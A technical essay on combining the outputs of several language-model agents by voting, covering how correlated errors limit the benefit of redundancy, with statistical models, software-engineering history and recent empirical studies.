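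Few research tasks have all of these features. Even in arithmetic, when Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations, its chance of a wrong answer varied sharply from one step to another. Choosing k from the average error rate would then give too few votes to the hardest steps, and no value of k would help where the most common answer was wrong. Meyerson and colleagues have started to test a broader version of MAKER in which agents also vote on how to divide the task. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit multiplications and 95% of the six-digit ones.

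### When independence does all the work

*The Six Sigma Agent* applies voting to business tasks such as reconciling invoices. Its system starts with five copies of each subtask and adds more, up to thirteen, when the vote is unclear. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million subtasks with models that each err 5% of the time, but an appendix explains that this figure was calculated with the binomial formula, not measured.

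The calculation also has problems. The formula actually gives about 1.0 errors per million for thirteen copies, and most subtasks never get that many copies. With the default settings, the vote ends once four of five answers match, so wrong majorities of four or five would alone cause about 30 errors per million under the paper's assumptions. The paper's formula for correlated errors allows even more, about 4,000 per million with the correlation of 0.08 that the paper reports for models from different companies.

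The paper's data on disagreement don't fit the model either. If five copies each erred independently 5% of the time, at least two would be wrong in only 2.3% of votes. The paper reports that about 11% of votes were contested, and gives a three-to-two split as an example. Some subtasks were probably much harder than others or had no clear right answer, and a single 5% error rate doesn't describe either kind.

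Other teams can make the same comparison. If three workers answer for each country and each independently makes an error 5% of the time, they should disagree in about 14% of votes. If they disagree far less often, and a graded sample confirms the 5% error rate, they are probably making the same mistakes. If they disagree far more often, the error rate may be higher than the team thinks, or the software may be treating equivalent answers as different.

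## Allowing for shared mistakes

In the running example, giving each country to three workers and accepting the majority answer raises the chance of a fully correct table from 33% to 79%, if the workers err independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 51% under the simplest model of shared mistakes. Under another model with the same correlation it is 32%, so the 40 extra worker runs give no improvement over one worker per country.

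### How many independent voters a group is worth

Let X be 1 if a copy is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each copy's X has variance ε(1 − ε), and an error correlation of ρ means that each pair of copies has covariance ρ · ε(1 − ε). The share of wrong votes among n copies is the average of their X values. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and dividing by n² gives

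Var(share of wrong votes) = ε(1 − ε) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent voters, the variance would be ε(1 − ε)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of copies. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote share varies about as much as that of ten independent voters.

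| Copies | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

The effective number is a quick way to see that more copies will add little. It doesn't give the error rate of the vote, which depends on how often more than half of the copies are wrong at once. The variance alone doesn't determine this, so calculating the error rate requires a model of how the copies come to share mistakes.

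### Three models of shared mistakes

In the common-shock model, which Anchan and Sen use as their worked example, a single draw decides every copy's result with probability ρ. Otherwise, the copies err independently. The shock could be a web page that all the workers read, whether it is right or wrong. A majority vote is then wrong with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ) · (error rate of an independent vote).

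For three workers with ε at 5% and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.025 + 0.5 × 0.00725 ≈ 2.9%. The chance that the whole table is right is

0.9714^20 × 0.98^4 × 0.99 ≈ 51%.

More copies reduce only the second term, so the error rate can't fall below ρε, or 2.5%. Five copies per country bring the chance of a correct table to 54%, and unlimited copies bring it to only 55%.

The second model assumes that some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed it for programs written separately from one specification. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen copy is wrong on a given item. Two copies that work separately are both wrong on that item with probability θ², and the average of θ² over all items is

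P(both wrong) = ε² + Var(θ),

where ε is the average of θ. The error correlation is therefore Var(θ)/(ε(1 − ε)). Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input. Separate work is not enough, because two workers who never communicate will still both tend to fail on the hard items.

With many copies, the majority vote on an item will almost always be right or wrong according to which is more likely for a single copy, so the floor is the share of items that a copy gets wrong more than half the time. Suppose 9.5% of countries are hard, and workers get those wrong 52.5% of the time and never get the others wrong. The average error rate is 5% and the error correlation is 0.5, as before. But a vote of three is wrong 5.1% of the time, and a vote of unlimited copies is wrong 9.5% of the time. Voting raises the error rate here because a single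 worker gets a hard country right almost half the time, while a large majority vote almost never does.

Difficulty can also vary without creating a floor on the vote's error rate. If workers never err on half the countries and err 10% of the time on the other half, the correlation is about 0.05 and the effective number of copies can't exceed 19. But a large enough vote is still practically always right, because most workers are right on every country.

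The third model, the one-factor Gaussian, lets difficulty vary smoothly. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use it for groups of language models. Each item has a random value U that all copies share, and each copy adds its own noise ξ, where both come from a standard normal distribution. The copy's score is

Z = √r · U + √(1 − r) · ξ,

and the copy is wrong if Z is below Φ⁻¹(ε). Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.645. The noise averages out over many copies, and the vote is wrong whenever √r · U alone is below the threshold. The floor is therefore

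Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r).

The parameter r is the correlation between the scores, which differs from the correlation ρ between the errors. Aksu uses one symbol for both, which makes them easy to confuse. For ε = 5%, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2 and gives a floor of 1.0%. A ρ of 0.5 requires an r of about 0.82, which gives a floor of 3.5%. Someone who measured ρ = 0.5 and used it as r would therefore underestimate the floor by more than a factor of three.

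Some evidence suggests that the Gaussian model describes real errors well. Turkmen and colleagues tested twelve language models on 8,366 true-or-false medical questions and fitted r separately for each pair. The Gaussian model closely reproduced how often three, six or nine language models were wrong on the same question, even though it was fitted only to pairs. Most of the language models were distinct, so copies of a single model may behave differently.

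### Equal correlations and unequal floors

The table compares the models for workers with an error rate of 5%. The last three rows all have an error correlation of 0.5.

| How copies err | Vote of three wrong | Floor | Table right, three copies | Table right, unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 0% | 79% | 91% |
| Common shock | 2.9% | 2.5% | 51% | 55% |
| One-factor Gaussian | 4.2% | 3.5% | 39% | 45% |
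| A few hard countries | 5.1% | 9.5% | 32% | 12% |

A team that has measured only ε and ρ can't tell which of the last three rows applies. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. But the two numbers do limit how high the floor can be. Anchan and Sen show that, if the copies err independently once the difficulty of the item is fixed and ε is below one half, the floor is at most

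ρε(1 − ε) / (ρε(1 − ε) + (1/2 − ε)²).

The term ρε(1 − ε) is the variance of θ, and 1/2 − ε is the distance from its average to one half, where the majority becomes wrong. If θ varies little and its average is far below one half, few items can have a θ above one half.

In Anchan and Sen's example, a worker has an error rate of 5.5%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.12 with those of its copies. Adding copies can lower the error rate only to a floor, which is 0.7% under a common shock and at most 3.1% under any model of this kind. Anchan and Sen use these figures to compare many copies with one agent that has the same total budget and thinks for longer. Longer thinking also has a floor. If that floor is above 3.1%, enough copies will do better, whatever the pattern of shared mistakes. If it is between 0.7% and 3.1%, which does better depends on the pattern.

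The bound is less useful when the correlation is high. For ε = 5% and ρ = 0.5 it is 10.5%, about twice the error rate of a single worker, so it doesn't guarantee that voting helps. The team then needs data on groups of copies. It can run nine copies on each item in a sample and count the items that five or more copies get wrong, which is much more informative than another estimate of ρ.

Such counts also show whether a checker could help. On the hard countries in the table's last row, at least one of three workers is right 86% of the time, so a checker that recognizes a right answer could correct most of the vote's errors. If wrong workers give different answers, a plurality vote could also correct many of them. But after a common shock all the workers are wrong, so even a perfect checker has no right answer to choose.

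*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for cases where a minority of agents is right and the majority wrong. It finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares the evidence for each branch. In such cases, it chose the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 82% of the time on harder competition problems. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, it was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The experiments used small open models, and stronger models may leave fewer outvoted right answers to recover.

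### Why shared mistakes help a series

Shared mistakes instead raise the chance of success when workers answer different questions and every answer must be right. The twenty workers in the running example have a 36% chance of making no errors if they err independently, but a 95% chance if they all err together or not at all.

Both cases average one wrong row per table. With independent errors, most tables contain one or two wrong rows. With fully shared errors, nineteen tables in twenty are entirely correct and the other is entirely wrong. If errors were instead spread evenly, every table would contain exactly one wrong row and none would be fully correct.

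The 95% is the most that shared mistakes can achieve, because, as Aksu notes, a series can't be more reliable than its least reliable part. A common shock with ρ = 0.5 across the workers gives

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95^20 ≈ 65%,

and with the leads and the root included, the chance of a correct table is 60% instead of 33%.

The benefit of shared mistakes depends on the client requiring every row to be correct. If the client accepts a table with at least seventeen correct rows, independent workers meet that standard 98.4% of the time, compared with 95% for workers who fail together. Independent workers do better here because they usually make few enough mistakes for the client to accept the table, whereas a shared failure makes every row wrong.

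In a tree that votes on each country, correlation between the copies for one country makes a correct table less likely, while correlation between different countries makes it more likely. This suggests using a different model for each of a country's copies and having every model cover all twenty countries. In the extreme case, each of three models independently has a 5% chance of being wrong about every country and is otherwise right about all of them. The vote then produces a correct table 0.99275 × 0.98^4 × 0.99 ≈ 91% of the time, compared with 79% if all sixty workers err independently. The gain with real models will be smaller, since their errors cluster only partly by model.

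A single correlation coefficient for the whole tree is misleading because more correlation between copies on the same subtask lowers the predicted success rate, while more correlation between different subtasks of the same task usually raises it. A team should estimate the two correlations separately.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that language models have prompted new experiments with it by making programs cheap to write.

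Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the classic test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

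The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed. One Irvine version failed on 97 tests, and one Virginia version also failed on 94 of them.

Their counts imply an average error correlation of only about 0.02, but this was enough to make the prediction far too optimistic. A vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times in a million tests. That is one-nineteenth as many failures as a single version, but more than 30 times the one failure that independence predicts. In general, shared failures outnumber coincidental ones once the correlation ρ is greater than about the error rate ε, so the more reliable the workers are, the less correlation it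 takes to invalidate a calculation that assumes independence.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings that several programmers reached independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these faults.

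The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics argued that the programmers had followed no common development standard, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which 82 faults were removed from six versions before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

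Knight and Leveson replied that the individual failure rates in their experiment were lower than any the critics had published. They also argued that a short specification allows more diversity, and that the critics' 64-page one had prescribed the algorithms. Above all, they pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence. Stricter development may still reduce shared failures, as the critics claimed, but none of the evidence they cited measured this.

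Another of the critics' objections matters more for agents than it did for missile software. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their outputs differed. The critics objected that a system gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no output has also failed, which is true of a controller that must act immediately. But a lead agent that gets three different answers about French law can usually ask again.

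Hardware engineers already allowed for common causes. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A standard correction is the common-cause factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes affecting every copy at once. Using this factor as ρ gives the common-shock model. If 10% of failures have a common cause, adding spare components cannot reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of ten.

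Diversity can do better than chance if it is deliberate. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The chance that two such versions are both wrong is

ε_A · ε_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the error rates of the two methods on each input. The covariance can be negative. Suppose one worker reads official texts and errs on 10% of the countries in one half of the list, while another reads English-language commentary and errs on 10% of those in the other half. Each has an average error rate of 5%, but they are never wrong about the same country, whereas independent workers would both be wrong once in 400 countries.

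Voting theory needed a similar correction. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) shows how Condorcet's theorem changes when voters are not independent.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that several versions of a program can be expected to be more reliable than one, but that researchers disagreed about how much, and that dependence in a particular system was hard to measure. The same is probably true of agents, although they are quicker to test. A team can run twenty copies of a worker on hundreds of test items in an afternoon, whereas Knight and Leveson needed 27 programmers and several months of computer time.

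### Which votes to check

Checking close votes first works well when workers err independently, but shared mistakes can reverse the best order for checking. Krishnamaneni and Kurni extend their nine-worker model so that 10% of cases involve a shared failure, such as a misleading source. Each worker still errs 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but much more often in a shared failure. The checker errs 2% of the time in both.

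Their formulas give the chance that the majority is wrong for each possible vote.

| Vote | Wrong, if workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Wrong, if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7 to 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8 to 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9 to 0 | 10% | 24% |

At 80%, a shared failure has the same pattern of votes as an ordinary case, but with right and wrong exchanged. Unanimous votes are equally common in both, so seeing one doesn't change the probability that a shared failure has occurred. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong 10% of the time, which is the overall frequency of shared failures. Answers chosen by a close vote are wrong more often, because ordinary mistakes also contribute.

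If each worker is wrong in 90% of shared failures, all nine are wrong in 0.9^9, or 39%, of those cases. All nine are right in only 0.8^9, or 13%, of ordinary cases. Because ordinary cases are nine times as common, most unanimous answers are still right, but almost a quarter are wrong.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare three ways of using a limited number of checks. One checks every vote of 6 to 3 or closer, another checks the same share of votes at random, and a third starts with the votes where a check is expected to remove the most errors.

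| Final error rate | Workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Workers err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases checked | 26.15% | 24.06% |
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Close votes checked | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random votes checked | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Most valuable checks first | 7.93% | 6.73% |

When the workers' error rate during shared failures is 80%, the best policy is to check close votes. At 90%, that policy is worse than checking at random, and the best one is to check unanimous votes first, then those of 5 to 4. The rise barely changes the error rate without checks, so a team couldn't detect it from overall accuracy.

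These results assume that the checker doesn't share the workers' mistakes. If it were always wrong during a shared failure, checking every answer in the milder case would raise the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%. Checking only answers decided by a 5-to-4 vote would lower the rate from 11.57% to 10.39%.

The model is synthetic, with binary votes and only two kinds of case, so its percentages don't carry over to a real system. A team can still copy the method, which is to grade a sample of answers at every vote margin, including unanimous ones, to find where the majority is most often wrong and where the checker corrects it. Grading only the disputed answers would never reveal the mistakes that all the workers share.

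## Measuring how often copies of one model err together

A team can run several copies of the model on the same set of labelled items to measure how often its workers make the same mistakes. The test gives the error correlation ρ and the share of items on which most copies fail.

### From repeated runs to an estimate

Suppose a team has five copies of a worker report on each of 200 countries, with the briefs, tools and sampling settings it will use in practice. The team then grades all 1,000 reports and counts how many copies were wrong about each country.

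| Copies wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 178 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In all, 50 reports are wrong, so ε is 5%. Five copies form ten pairs per country, or 2,000 pairs in total. If w copies are wrong about a country, then w(w − 1)/2 of its pairs are wrong together. These add up to 55 pairs, or 2.75%, which gives

ρ = (P(both wrong) − ε²) / (ε(1 − ε)) = (0.0275 − 0.0025)/0.0475 ≈ 0.53.

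This is a form of intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting for repeated runs of agents on benchmarks.

Three or more copies were wrong about eight countries, so a majority vote would fail on 4% of countries if the wrong copies gave the same answer. If the copies erred independently, the vote would fail on about 0.1%. In the running example, a 4% failure rate gives a 40% chance of a fully correct table, compared with 89% if errors were independent and 33% with one worker per country.

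The sample size here is 200 countries, not 1,000 reports. With eight failures among 200 countries, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 2.0% to 7.7%, which puts the chance of a correct table between 18% and 60%. For ρ, the team can use a bootstrap: draw 200 countries at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all five results for each, then recalculate ρ. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval, roughly 0.3 to 0.7 here.

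For two different models with error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the formula becomes

ρ = (P(both wrong) − ε₁ε₂) / √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) · ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

If two models have different error rates, ρ can't reach 1. A model that errs 10% of the time and one that errs 5% of the time can both be wrong on at most 5% of items, which caps ρ at 0.69. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore also reports ρ as a fraction of its maximum.

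The number of items needed depends on how often the workers err. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The estimate of their shared errors settled after about 200 items, but these models erred about a third of the time. A worker that errs 5% of the time would need about 1,300 items to make as many mistakes.

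Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. This check gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove only 11%.

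### Telling the causes apart

Shared weights, a shared brief, shared evidence, ambiguous items and wrong answer keys can all raise ρ. They need different remedies, so the team should test for each one separately.

| Suspected cause | Test | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Switch half the copies to another model | Errors coincide less across models than within one |
| Shared brief | Reword the brief for half the copies | Errors coincide less across wordings than within one |
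| Shared evidence | Give half the copies a different source | Errors follow the source |
| Ambiguous items | Have several experts label each item separately | The experts disagree too |
| Wrong answer key | Recheck items where most copies give the same "wrong" answer | The copies were right |

Wrong answer keys inflate the measured correlation especially when workers rarely err. Suppose each copy errs independently on 4% of items, and another 1% of items have a wrong key, so every copy is marked wrong on them. The measured ρ is then 0.19, even though the copies' actual errors are independent.

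Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) looked for wrong answers in the answer key to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, they flagged 29 questions on which their 15 open models roughly agreed but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They could check the true value for four of these, and the models were right each time. Removing all 29 questions lowered the typical shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key weren't the main cause of that error.

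The data also include an unplanned test of how a shared prompt affects errors. Some runs used an older prompt and others a revised one, but all the agents in a team had the same prompt. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this produced a correlation of 0.65 between teammates' errors, even after subtracting the model's average error on each question. Subtracting the average for each run instead nearly eliminated the correlation.

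Ambiguity explained little of the correlation between judges' errors in Kohli's experiment, where 100 people labeled each item. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 independent votes, compared with 2.18 on all 1,000 items. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided people to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. This suggests that the judges' errors coincide for reasons beyond how much an item divides people. Difficulty could still be a cause, because the items that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people.

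For programs, ambiguity seems to matter more. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and different agents had introduced the same few bugs.

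Missing evidence or a faulty question can also make every model fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten hardest. Two were about a resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one was about a court ruling issued after the models' training. Another had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Adding a sixteenth model without access to the documents would not have helped with any of these.

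### Numerical error, joint failure and the same wrong choice

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. They split each error into the model's average error on the question, which all its answers share, and a remainder that differs from answer to answer. If A is the variance of the shared part across questions, and B is the average variance of the remainder, the correlation between two answers from one model is

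A / (A + B).

The median across models was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.10 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the errors on each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%. After three rounds of debate, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the shared part of the error was almost unchanged. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their thinking modes off, so current reasoning models could do better.

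Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured wrong verdicts instead. They had 28 models vote four times each on whether to approve or reject 1,557 items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking maths solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. They then estimated the correlation between the hidden scores of the one-factor Gaussian model. For repeated votes by one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. At an error rate of 5%, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.27.

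In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 language models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers can get these problems right. The Gaussian model, fitted to pairs of language models, predicted only 2.1%. Turkmen and colleagues had found that the Gaussian model fits well, but they tested it on groups of at most nine. In Chen's data, the gap between the observed and predicted rates was absent for pairs and grew with the number of language models. Some of the 17 problems might have wrong answer keys, which would also make every model appear to fail.

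The answer format can change how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen asked 79 difficult science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. A likely reason is that when dozens of models choose from four options, at least one will often guess right. A correlation measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how often workers that write reports err together.

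Other studies measure how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and for more accurate models from different companies. In the Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

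A team can use this kind of agreement to judge whether a plurality vote could work when most copies are wrong, but not to estimate how often they are wrong together. Two models with error rates of 5% could both be wrong on only one question in 400, as independence predicts, and still choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong. In Kohli's results, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items but gave the same wrong label on only 29 of them.

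| Study | Quantity | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of numerical errors | 0.906 | 0.591 |
| Li and Hai | Correlation of hidden scores | 1.00 (median) | about 0.6 |
| Chen | Error correlation, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Kohli | Error correlation | not measured | 0.39 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | not measured | 42% and 60% |
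| Manrique and colleagues | Same wrong option among failing models | not measured | 87% |

Only the values from Chen and Kohli can serve directly as ρ in the voting formulas. They vary with the test, and Chen's averages for different models ranged from 0.25 to 0.53. As a rough guide, suppose three workers, each with a 5% error rate, vote on each country, and their shared mistakes follow the common-shock model. The chance of a fully correct table is then 39% with ρ = 0.8, as for copies of one model, and 56% with ρ = 0.4, as for different models. These values of ρ come from exam questions rather than country reports, so the results can't replace a team's own test.

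### How dependence moves the best threshold

A team that uses several checkers must decide how many approvals a report needs. Suppose five checkers each approve 80% of good reports and 25% of bad ones. Good and bad reports are equally common, and accepting a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The team should then accept a report only if its number of approvals is at least four times as likely for a good report as for a bad one.

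If the checkers err independently, a good report is 28 times as likely as a bad one to get exactly four approvals, and 2.3 times as likely to get exactly three. The best rule is therefore to require at least four. If the checkers' hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, a good report is only about 3.3 times as likely to get exactly four approvals, so the best rule is to require all five. Dependence makes each extra approval weaker evidence, which can instead lower the best threshold when rejecting good reports is the worse mistake.

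Li and Hai tested this by estimating error rates and correlations on half of their items and choosing thresholds for the other half. They measured loss as the share of good items rejected plus a weighted share of bad items accepted, multiplied by 100. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold to suit the weight, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but about four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the weight. A team that has to choose what to do first should therefore start by working out how much each kind of error matters.

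### What different models add

Mixing models reduces shared errors but can bring in weaker voters. Suppose a worker with an error rate of 5% votes with two others that each err 20% of the time, and all three err independently. If wrong workers give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong 5.6% of the time, so the best worker does better alone. The two weaker workers help only if they each err less than about 19% of the time.

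Chen's results show the same pattern in real models. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier one. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On maths problems the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

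In the Colombian test, the 15 models averaged 74.6% of questions right, a vote of all 15 got 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been useful to someone who couldn't tell in advance which model was best. Someone with labelled test items can identify the best model and use it alone, which is cheaper than paying for all 15.

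Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar limit. A mix of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each model, but it was no better than a team of copies of the best one. None of the 4,928 mixtures they scored was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

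The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they err independently. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the models came from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the original nine were worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

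Testing how models fail together is a better way to choose them. Turkmen and colleagues build a group one model at a time, each time adding the model that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the group already provides. On three datasets, this did better than taking the most accurate models. In one medical example, a group of four models from different families, averaging 72% accuracy, got the answer right, while a group of three GPT models averaging 81% got it wrong. They also prove that the most accurate models would always be the best choice if errors were independent.

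### Changing the prompt, the evidence or the test

Rewording prompts is cheaper than paying for several models, but it has done little to stop copies of one model from erring together. In Kohli's experiment, changing the wording, reordering the labels and making sampling more random all left the judges worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports an effort to diversify votes in a mathematics competition by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not help, and the choice of model mattered far more. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, making sampling more random quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the team's error by only about 1%. Giving each agent a different method of estimation reduced error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not significant after correcting for the number of methods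 tried.

Asking models to reason can increase the overlap. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of effective votes in Kohli's panel from 2.18 to 1.94. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore makes agreement between copies weaker evidence that they are right, though it doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

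There is less evidence on giving workers different sources or tools. Error went up when Fortuna and Bertalanič supplied a fixed list of reference values, but they had already asked the models to leave the multiplication to a calculator, which had itself made the results worse. They did not test having the models search for facts about each question. The Colombian questions about missing documents give good reason to expect that better evidence would help, but they don't show how much. For the country reports, a team could give one worker the official text and another a regulator's guidance, then measure whether their errors coincide less often.

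A check that doesn't depend on a model, such as running a program or comparing a quotation with a statute, can identify a right answer that the majority rejected. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so a perfect check could raise accuracy there by 14 points over the vote. It has less to correct when the voters are copies of one model. In the test of 200 countries above, a perfect check could correct five of the eight failed votes, but not the three where all five copies were wrong.

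Asking another model to overrule the vote is less promising. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared three ways of overriding the vote on competition mathematics problems: further reasoning by the same model, running programs, and reasoning by a different model. A different model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but the comparisons didn't show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

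### Where voting has worked

Voting can help even when errors are far from independent. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs. A single program averaged 387 failures in a million tests, while a majority vote of three averaged 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The programs came from different agents, models and programming languages. Each had first passed 200 tests, a screen that removed 21 of the original 69 programs, so no vote included an obviously broken program.

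Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that combining five programs raised the share of 224 programming problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and for programs from a single model the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

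Sampling one model several times and taking its most common answer, known as self-consistency, works when its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. In a small test by Fortuna and Bertalanič, where models estimated how many objects were in a container, averaging reduced the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 21.7%. Answers to the same question varied more in that test than in their other tests. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4, lower than the 78.5 from a single call. The runs often misread a video in the same way, for example by counting one person twice across two shots.

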